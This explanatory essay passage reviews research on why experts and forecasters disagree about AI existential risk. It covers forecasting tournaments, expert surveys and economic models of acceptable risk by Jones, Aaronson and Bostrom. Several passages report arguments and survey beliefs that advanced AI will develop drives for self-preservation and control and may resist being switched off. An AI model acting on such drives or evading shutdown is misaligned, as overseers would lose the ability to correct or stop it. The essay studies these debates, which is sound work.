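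To calculate the expected gap in 2030, the researchers needed a single probability that the evaluators would find the abilities. They turned each person's probability into odds (15 to 85 for Blake and 31.5 to 68.5 for Yael), multiplied the odds together and took the square root, which gives a probability of about 22 per cent. A 22 per cent chance of a 30.3-point gap and a 78 per cent chance of a 19.2-point gap give an expected gap of 21.7 points.

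The published figure is slightly lower, at 21.48 points, or 5.35 per cent less than the original gap. The researchers measured the 5.35 per cent on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in percentage points. By either method, the best question they found would be expected to narrow the 22.7-point disagreement by only about one point.

The expected change is so small partly because people can't coherently expect to change their minds in a particular direction. With Yael's own 31.5 per cent, the expected gap in 2030 is still 22.7 points, because the chance that she will be more worried exactly balances the chance that she will be less worried. With Blake's 15 per cent, the expected gap shrinks to 20.9 points. All of the expected narrowing comes from Blake's lower estimate of the chance that the evaluators will find anything.

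If the evaluators found nothing, Yael would worry less and the gap between Yael and Blake would shrink. If they found the abilities, both would worry more, but Yael's estimate would rise much further, widening the gap. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but saw only a 1 per cent chance of the discovery.

People may also disagree about what such a discovery means. James, one of the sceptics, objected that a model might barely pass the test, never use the abilities outside it and cause no harm. He added that people would probably respond by improving their safeguards. Some of the concerned participants said the discovery would reassure them slightly, because it would show that the tests worked. Bengio and LeCun likewise drew opposite lessons from the Hugging Face break-in.

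Several popular topics made surprisingly poor cruxes. The median person in either camp would not have changed their estimate on learning whether US economic growth would average at least 4 per cent from 2023 to 2030, or whether the government would require AI to be tested before release. Progress in mathematics was not a much better crux. The median sceptic gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, while the median concerned participant gave 10 per cent. AI has since solved such problems, but the concerned group had expected this to make them slightly less worried, and the sceptics had expected it to hardly change their views.

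Participants disagreed about what an economic boom would mean for the risk of catastrophe. If the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 would think catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely and four would not change their estimates. Some reasoned that such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought that AI capable of producing it would also be capable of great harm. Each camp included people of both opinions. Technologists who expect the same economic growth could therefore disagree about whether it makes catastrophe more or less likely.

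### Whose change of mind would count

Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the danger. The median sceptic would learn nothing from the answer to that second question. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

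The safety researchers' opinions could therefore widen the disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant, put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent and would lower that to 15 per cent if the researchers halved their own estimates, but raise it to about 34 per cent if they did not. Claire, a sceptic, put the chance at one in a billion and would keep that estimate either way. Since both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, the expected gap between them grew from 30 points to 33.

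This could be a sign of group loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants were treating their peers' opinions as evidence. If a careful forecaster you trust becomes alarmed, she has probably learned something alarming. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, technologists may give little weight to a fact they hear from outside their own group.

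### The next thousand years

The two camps' long-term forecasts were much closer. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned group.

The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes. Besides extinction, it included AI halving the world's population or making people so miserable that they rated their lives below 4 out of 10 on average. These are the median probabilities:

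| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The last row is not the sum of the others, because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers. (The last row comes from the chance people gave to none of the outcomes happening.)

The near-agreement comes partly from the longer period and partly from the wider range of outcomes. For existential catastrophe before 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes, it was about five times as high before 2100 and only a third higher over a thousand years. Many sceptics evidently thought that AI could do terrible damage, but that killing nearly everybody would be very hard and the worst outcomes would take centuries.

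Thousand-year forecasts are little better than guesses, as many participants admitted, but the difference in timing could still affect enthusiasm. Unlike someone who expects the danger within decades, a person who expects it after 2200 can welcome AI now and leave later generations to deal with the risk.

But the sceptics were not necessarily enthusiasts. One said "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying just as they would to a 25 per cent chance. The collaboration measured how likely people thought a disaster was, but not whether they wanted AI soon.

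The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median sceptic expected this by 2450, about 350 years after AI would probably have outdone people at most mental work. Sceptics explained the delay by saying that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that AI might cost too much to use widely. They gave a 20 per cent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4 per cent for the concerned group.

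Someone can expect AI's abilities to improve quickly but its effects to arrive slowly, because people and organisations take time to change. For example, a hospital might have software that diagnoses patients better than its doctors do and still need years to change its procedures and train its staff.

On this view, "How powerful will the technology be?" combines two questions, what AI can do and how much it will have changed society by a given date. If hospitals, courts and ministries reorganised themselves around AI within a year or two, that would count against this view, but another mathematical proof by AI would not.

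### Base rates and multi-step arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the two groups began from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and from base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The concerned participants tended to start from the idea that a more intelligent species is dangerous to a less intelligent one, as humans were to large mammals on most continents.

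The precedent a forecaster starts from can determine their estimate of extinction risk before they consider AI itself. Humans have existed for roughly 3,000 centuries without dying out, so a forecaster who knew nothing else might put the chance of extinction in the next century at about 1 in 3,000. But in none of those centuries did people live alongside a machine more intelligent than they were. A forecaster who starts from the fate of the large mammals that humans hunted will get a far higher number, though mammoths did not design humans and could not test them first. Sceptical and concerned participants agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, and the concerned participants applied it to the claim that people would survive alongside something much more intelligent.

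The groups also disagreed about theoretical arguments with many steps. One example is Hinton's argument that an AI with almost any task will pursue subgoals such as staying in operation, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. The sceptics granted that this was possible but wanted to see it happen in real systems. The concerned participants gave more weight to the argument itself, because a demonstration might come too late.

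Teshi, a concerned participant, said that sceptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has five items and each person multiplies the probabilities. A sceptic who gives each failure a 25 per cent chance gets a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction. A concerned participant who is 95 per cent confident that people will get each thing right gets a 77 per cent chance that they will get all five right, and so a 23 per cent chance of disaster. These numbers are invented, but they give results close to the two groups' medians without an extreme estimate at any step.

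Both calculations can mislead because they treat connected events as independent. Once a hostile AI is far more capable than people, the later steps towards extinction become more likely, so the sceptic's estimate of the risk may be too low. People who get four safety problems right will probably be good at the fifth, so the concerned participant's estimate may be too high. The two disagree about whether a disaster needs several failures at once or only one. Evidence about AI and the institutions around it can bear on that question, but people who compare only their final percentages may never notice that they disagree about it.

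The sceptics' distrust of long arguments is generally reasonable, since many confident theories about new technology have failed. But superforecasters earned their reputation on much shorter-term questions, which were open for an average of 214 days in the project that tested them. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades. They do not know why some people trust precedents and others trust arguments, but they suggest that knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives may all contribute.

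### How the early forecasts fared

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, but the experts were closer.

You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found the same tendency more widely. Both groups had badly underestimated AI's progress, and the superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to benchmark results that occurred.

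These errors are evidence against the assumption that AI would develop slowly, which supported some of the low estimates of risk. Sceptics who thought that 2100 was too soon for dangerous AI now have a reason to raise their estimates. Faster progress on mathematics problems should matter much less to sceptics who already expected powerful AI by 2100 but doubted that it would try to kill everyone, or could. The experts' more accurate forecast of the Olympiad date also doesn't show that they are right about extinction, which depends on many things that a mathematics contest doesn't test.

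The institute has since created a standing group of forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It asked them how likely AI progress was to be slow, moderate or rapid by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it could write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported in 2025 that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance and the slow one 28 per cent.

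Critics objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress and that panellists had no slower option. The institute replied that panellists were choosing the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The critics' objection is now much weaker, because AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

A stronger objection was that the percentages were not probabilities, because the question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario when they looked back at the end of 2030. Suppose one forecaster is 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of the panel will choose slow progress, and another is 99 per cent sure of it. Both will answer "30 per cent". The institute accepted the point and, in December 2025, changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The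 figures therefore suggest that experts expect substantial progress, but they do not measure how likely experts think each scenario is.

Wording matters even more for very small probabilities. When Karger and colleagues asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was about 1 in 15 million, instead of 5 per cent. The sceptics and the concerned participants answered the same questions, so wording can't easily explain the gap between them, but its effect on the estimates is a good reason not to take anybody's exact percentage too seriously.

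### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The experts rated their agreement with nine statements about AI and said when people should build AGI, with possible answers ranging from never to as fast as possible. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. This is one of the few surveys to measure both beliefs about AI and something close to enthusiasm.

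The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they wanted more caution. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI was 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

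This is what we would expect if different beliefs about AI explain the difference in enthusiasm. The survey can't show that the beliefs came first, though, since someone who is excited about AGI may find it easy to believe that it could be switched off. The clusters also don't divide the profession neatly in two, since 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

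Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety research, and suggests that some people doubt the danger because they don't know this research. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent thought people could always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

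The paper gives conflicting figures for how many experts knew of instrumental convergence, a central argument in the dispute. According to the abstract, only 21 per cent had heard of it. In the detailed results, 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The remaining 16 per cent must have known a little, so at least 37 per cent had heard of the idea, plus anyone in the 63 per cent who had "only heard of it". The abstract therefore understates the experts' familiarity with the argument, though most still knew almost nothing about it.

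People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one per cent agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. The familiarity questions partly measured whether people had read a particular literature, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read it.

The safety researchers in the sample may account for much of the correlation. They made up only 9 per cent of respondents, at most about ten people, and most came through a fellowship in AI safety. They knew the terms better than the others and were far more worried. If they knew "instrumental convergence" well and familiarity made no difference among everyone else, the correlation across the whole sample would still be about −0.2. AI Impacts' much larger survey also gives little support to the idea that people worry less because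 they know less, since researchers who had hardly thought about the effects of superhuman AI gave the same median estimate of the danger as researchers in general.

Field tested more directly whether reading changes opinions by giving each person one of four short texts at random. One was an excerpt from Bill Joy's 2000 warning, two argued that advanced AI was dangerous, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. No text changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Reading a few pages evidently does not turn enthusiasts into pessimists, though with 87 people divided among four texts, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

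People in this survey who were more familiar with the terms tended to be more concerned, but a short reading did little to make sceptics more worried, and neither did a median of 80 hours' work in the adversarial collaboration. People may mostly learn the terms because they are already worried. Or the arguments may persuade some people on first hearing, while the rest are hard to persuade later. The sceptics in the collaboration had already resisted one round of argument in the tournament. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to teach the ideas to randomly chosen students who had never met them, and ask for their opinions before the course and a year after it.

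Ignorance could not be the whole explanation, because it exists on both sides. The most concerned people in the survey knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning. Field cites the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments about very advanced systems. This closely resembles the split between the superforecasters and the safety researchers. An engineer and a philosopher could each be partly right in calling the other uninformed.

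### What podcast guests argue about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analysed interviews with leading enthusiasts and critics of AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, whereas the previous studies used people's answers to researchers' questions. It used several large language models to break each argument into its premises and sort these into five types: current facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about cause and effect, and value judgements. It then compared speakers who had reached opposite conclusions, whether or not they had met.

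A September 2026 revision of the analysis covers 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Disagreements about existential risk and about AI's effect on jobs came mainly from forecasts and claims about cause and effect. Values and definitions mattered much more when guests discussed AI companions. For example, two guests could accept that a chatbot makes people feel less lonely and still disagree about whether people should want that kind of connection.

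Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. LeCun argued that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, that personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages much as spam filters block spam, and that discoveries will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy compared permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run for a century or more without a single error while the system kept changing itself, and an extinction would leave no second chance.

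LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, so that shared value can't explain why they reached opposite conclusions. They also agree about what AI can do at present, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people will be able to recover from its failures. LeCun's argument depends on a long series of small mistakes that people can correct, while Yampolskiy's depends on a single mistake that can't be corrected.

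The method may still miss some disagreements about values, because speakers often leave their values unstated. The models had to infer 42.5 per cent of the value judgements from the rest of what a guest said, compared with about 9 per cent of the factual claims. The podcast also focuses on science and technology, which encourages guests to talk about mechanisms. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about motives, so a guest may have used a cause-and-effect argument for a belief that came from temperament or friends.

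LeCun's and Yampolskiy's conclusions were both about whether people can keep AI under control, so comparing them could show how large each man thinks the danger is, but not how much danger he would accept to get AI's benefits.

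## How much danger a benefit is worth

In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagined an AI that could answer the deepest questions people have asked, such as how gravity fits with quantum theory, what came before the Big Bang and why anything exists at all. He wanted to know the answers, but not if everyone would die straight afterwards. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers. He admitted that his own might be as high as 2 per cent.

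Some readers thought Aaronson meant that AI had a 2 per cent chance of destroying humanity. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he pointed out that he had never said so. He then put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent as well. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going on "with extreme caution". The earlier figure was the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge, such as an understanding of gravity. New evidence about AI could raise his estimate of the danger to 10 per cent without changing how much risk he would accept.

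The Faust parameter is the highest risk a person would accept for a specific benefit. Someone who is bored by physics and whose father has Alzheimer's disease might accept no danger for answers to its open questions, but a good deal for a cure. So two people can agree about how likely a catastrophe is, and even about what AI will achieve, and still disagree about whether to go ahead, as Ana and Tom do.

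### An AI that makes people rich and might kill them

Aaronson reached his figure by introspection. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones instead calculated cutoffs from how much people value wealth and life.

Suppose people can switch on an AI that makes the economy grow at a rate g but has a constant chance δ per year of killing everyone. If they run it for T years, humanity's chance of survival is e^(−δT), and each survivor's consumption (what they spend on goods and services) grows from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors enjoy their higher consumption for good. If u(c) is the well-being a person gets from a year of consumption c, and death counts as zero, the best T is the one that maximises

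e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI slightly longer has a benefit and a cost. The benefit is g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the well-being from one more unit of consumption. The cost is δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything. People should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. A typical valuation of a 40-year-old's life is $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, and average consumption is around $40,000 a year.

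If the AI produces growth of 10 per cent a year and a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, g/δ is 10. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. They should run the AI until v, which starts at 6, reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

With γ = 1, and today's consumption set at 1, v equals 6 + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. To reach 10, ln c has to reach 4, so consumption must grow about 55-fold. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57 per cent. Jones's results are:

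| γ | Growth in consumption | Years of running the AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

Two people can therefore agree on the growth, the yearly danger and the present value of life but accept different chances of extinction. Someone who still gets a lot out of becoming 50 times richer may accept a one in three chance, while someone who doesn't may accept only a one in 25 chance.

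If the yearly danger is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5. Since v is already 6, everybody in the table should switch the AI off at once. The dividing line is a yearly danger of about 1.7 per cent (10 divided by 6) for every γ, so in this version of the model γ affects only when people should stop the AI, not whether they should start it. Someone with γ = 1 and someone with γ = 2 would agree to launch it, then disagree four or five years later about whether to stop.

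The same figures show how much the probabilities still matter. When the yearly danger rises by one percentage point, a person with γ = 1 goes from accepting a 33 per cent chance of extinction to accepting none. Jones says he made up both values of δ, and nobody knows the true value well enough to say whether it is above or below 1.7 per cent.

The value of a year of life also varies from person to person. With γ = 2, it is 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average, and that person should start the AI if the yearly danger is below 4 per cent. For someone who consumes twice the average, the value is 13 and the limit is about 0.8 per cent. Jones concludes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI. By that reasoning, the billionaires who finance AI should be among the most cautious people in the industry. If they are not, they must think the danger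 is small or want something other than more consumption.

### If AI also lengthens lives

One thing a billionaire might want is more time. Jones's second model allows for this. People face a single choice between never using the AI and using it at a one-off risk of extinction. Without it, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate either stays the same or halves, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. These are the highest risks worth taking:

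| γ | 10% growth, same lifespans | 10% growth, lifespans doubled | Infinite consumption, same lifespans | Infinite consumption, lifespans doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ = 2, well-being in a year is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, and the 1 per cent death rate raises the total discount rate to 2 per cent. A permanent well-being of 7 would then be worth 7/0.02 = 350. Because well-being only approaches 7 as people get richer, the actual value falls short of 350 by 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 with ordinary growth and 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with AI, which leaves 325 and 341.7. The faster growth from AI therefore makes the future only 5 per cent better, which justifies a risk of only 4.9 per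 cent.

When the death rate halves, the 350 rises to 7/0.015, or 466.7. Subtracting a shortfall of 8.7 leaves the future with AI worth 458, 41 per cent more than the 325 it is worth without AI. A 29 per cent chance of losing the 458 would cancel that gain.

Life extension changes the answer so much because extra money can only raise the value of a year of life from 6 towards the ceiling of 7, while each extra year adds nearly 7. Jones adds that extinction and ordinary death are "in the same units". Someone trying to stay alive cares about the total chance of dying, so a lower chance of dying from cancer can make up for a new chance of dying from AI.

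The table also shows that people can have different risk cutoffs even if they are equally willing to take risks. If two economists both have γ = 2, the one who thinks AI will only make people richer should accept a 4.9 per cent risk, while the one who thinks it will double lifespans should accept 29 per cent. Their disagreement is about how good success would be, which evidence from medicine could settle.

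Jones finds that if γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. He calls this unappealing and sees it as a reason to take values above 1 more seriously.

### Forty years against 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom starts by counting years of life and ignoring money. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07 per cent a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone, people can expect to live (1 − x) × 1,400 more years with a launch and 40 without one. A launch therefore increases life expectancy if x is below about 97 per cent.

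Bostrom objects to comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette. He instead compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without an operation but may die during it.

The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even would be 33 per cent. The 97 per cent figure also depends on treating a year of life in the distant future as equal to one now. If people instead discount the future by 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century away counts for about a twentieth as much as a year today, and Bostrom's assumptions give a break-even of about 44 per cent.

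The calculation also compares launching now only with never launching, when people could wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r. Meanwhile people go on dying at the present rate, m₀, which is 1 in 40 per year. After a successful launch the rate would be m₁, or 1 in 1,400. Maximising people's expected years of life leads to a simple rule, which is to wait until the risk has fallen to

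(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and to launch immediately if it is already lower. The waiting times below come from the table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column comes from the rule.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is now 5% | Wait if 20% | Wait if 50% | Wait if 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
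| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and it need not last long if progress is very fast. In the model, it is never best to wait as long as a year when the risk is 5 per cent, the median answer among AI researchers. But launching immediately is not always best when the risk is below 97 per cent. If the risk were 95 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, it would be best to wait about 15 years.

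In later versions of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest once researchers have a finished AGI to study. In many of these versions, the best policy is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before putting it to general use.

The best launch date differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a launch and less time to wait for one, so by this reasoning they should generally want it sooner than healthy young people. Hinton is in his late seventies but wants a slowdown. Bostrom allows for such cases, since an old person may think AI is more dangerous than the model assumes, or may worry about a grandchild.

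Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. No one person can choose the date, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes. In comments under an online copy of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue for counting only the interests of people now alive, or endorse that view all things considered. He thinks this view may be part of a more complicated morality and wanted to see where it leads.

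### Paying for a safer gamble

People can reduce a risk by spending money as well as by waiting. Jones (2025) considers how much they should spend in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* If a life is worth $10 million, escaping a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the American economy produces per person in a year. That could justify spending 5 per cent of national income every year for two decades. By comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's income during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a 0.3 per cent risk of death.

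Such spending is worthwhile only if it works. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the danger, the value of life and how much spending could reduce the risk. The best amount to spend averaged about 8 per cent of national income, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, concludes that spending at least 1 per cent a year is justified in most of the cases considered, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

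Someone can be willing to accept a high risk and still support spending a lot to reduce it. A person who would accept a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if there were no alternative should still pay a great deal to reduce it to 5 per cent.

### People who do not exist yet

Philosophers call Bostrom's approach person-affecting because it counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later. In 2003, Bostrom argued from the impersonal view that even a very long delay in developing technology could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

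A rough calculation shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose that, without extinction, humanity would last another million years at its present size, and that AI would do nothing for later generations. Extinction would then destroy about a million years of future life per person alive today. A launch is worthwhile only if (1 − x) × 1,001,400 is greater than 1,000,040, so the break-even risk is about 0.14 per cent instead of 97. A reader could therefore accept all of Bostrom's forecasts and still tolerate only a seven-hundredth of the risk.

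Counting future people can make a person more or less cautious, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. Jones tested the effect of discounting the future much less, in the case where AI makes consumption infinite and γ is 2. If lifespans stay the same, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, and it approaches zero as the discounting disappears. But if AI doubles lifespans, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation lives longer too. In Jones's simpler example, a fixed number of people are born each year, so doubling their lifespans doubles the total amount of life in the future. Someone who adds it all up would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction.

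Few people would want to bet humanity's future on a coin toss, even for that prize. A likely reason, as Jones points out, is that many people feel a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies is much worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity, while his models treat the two as equal. His example also leaves out the possibility of waiting. If researchers could make the AI safe within a century, nearly all the people who will ever live would get their longer lives without the coin toss.

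The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, was appalled by Bostrom's paper. He complains that Bostrom published the calculation for living people and put off the one for future generations, which may never appear. He holds Bostrom responsible for that choice because the people who run AI companies may treat the result as encouragement. He also thinks the model ignores what people actually want. He guesses that ordinary people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. He is also shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody builds superintelligence.

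The complaint about future generations is a strong reason not to treat 97 per cent as advice, because most people care at least somewhat about what happens after they die. It doesn't identify an error in the arithmetic, though, and the paper's subtitle limits its scope to "existing people". How much people care is harder to say. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader cited research by Schubert and others in which people did not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. A critic of the paper replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. Häggström's guess about ordinary people's answers may well be right, but he gives no survey to support it.

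His point about consent would stand even if everyone accepted Bostrom's numbers. A heart patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks only his own life, but if Ana launched AGI at a 5 per cent risk, she would also risk the life of Tom, who would have refused. Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that people can study the trade-offs whoever makes the final decision. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether a company may make the decision by itself, and two people with the same risk cutoff could disagree about that.

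### Timid, or rich enough already?

In Jones's models, γ describes only how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists call it the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which can make it sound like a measure of temperament.

The two ideas are easy to confuse because a person who gets little from extra money will also turn down many gambles. Suppose someone is offered a coin toss that will either double her income for life or cut it. If her γ is 1, she should accept a possible cut of up to a half. If it is 2, she should accept no more than a third, and if it is 3, about a quarter. She may calmly refuse a larger cut because the money she could lose matters more to her than the money she could win.

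Jones's results show that γ does not measure fear of danger. With γ = 3, people refuse a 2 per cent risk of extinction in return for rapid growth, but accept a 26 per cent risk if they also get to live twice as long. Someone who mainly feared danger would presumably refuse both. These people refuse the first gamble because they are already rich enough that buying more, such as the fourth flat-screen television in Jones's 2025 slides, would add little to their lives.

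Fox-Glassman and Weber's formula subtracts a weighted risk from the benefit, which helps to separate γ from caution. A higher γ reduces the benefit, while the weight on risk, b, is much closer to what people mean by caution. Jones's models have no similar weight and simply multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Someone who feels that a 1 per cent chance of extinction is more than a hundredth as bad as extinction would have a lower cutoff than Jones calculates for the same γ and the same benefits.

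Bostrom also uses a γ, but his applies to years of life. He observes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. To reflect this, he takes a value of 0.26 from health economics research, which makes the recommended waits somewhat longer. This caution is quite mild, since a person with that value would still accept up to a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double her remaining years.

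Suppose someone would accept at most a 10 per cent chance of dying in exchange for doubling her remaining years of life. Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes about five doublings. If she would accept the same risk for each doubling, and both lifespans were certain, she should accept a risk of about 42 per cent for the whole gain, compared with Bostrom's 97 per cent. Personality might affect an answer like hers more than it affects Jones's γ, because she has to imagine dying rather than forgoing an extra purchase.

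### Founders and scientists

Jones has suggested that occupation might matter. Next to the 33 per cent result in his 2025 slides, he wrote, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" If founders had a γ close to 1 and scientists had one of 2 or 3, they could agree on all the facts and still have very different cutoffs. In the model with a single gamble and unchanged lifespans, founders would accept a 35 per cent risk and scientists 4.9 or 1.9 per cent. (The slides give "2% or less" for both 2 and 3, which fits the earlier paper's figure for 3 but not for 2.)

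Jones put this as a question, and his slides contain no measurements of entrepreneurs or scientists. The most obvious evidence for it, that founders start companies even though most companies fail, is weaker than it looks. A founder may be overconfident. If she believes her company has an 80 per cent chance of success, she doesn't think she is taking much of a risk. She may also be spending investors' money and able to return to a well-paid job, in which case her choice is little evidence of how she would feel about a risk of death.

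Famous founders are a particularly misleading sample. Suppose 100 founders risk everything on one product and another 100 protect themselves against failure. If five of the first group become billionaires and none of the second do, every billionaire will have risked everything, even though half the founders were careful.

Evidence about scientists' cutoffs is no better. Aaronson's 2 per cent is one man's figure for a prize that is only knowledge. He might give quite a different figure for a cure for ageing, and a less curious scientist might give a far lower one for the same prize. The large surveys asked AI researchers how likely a catastrophe is, but not how likely it would have to be before they would stop. When Field asked experts how soon people should build AGI, their answers reflected both how much danger they expected and how much they would accept.

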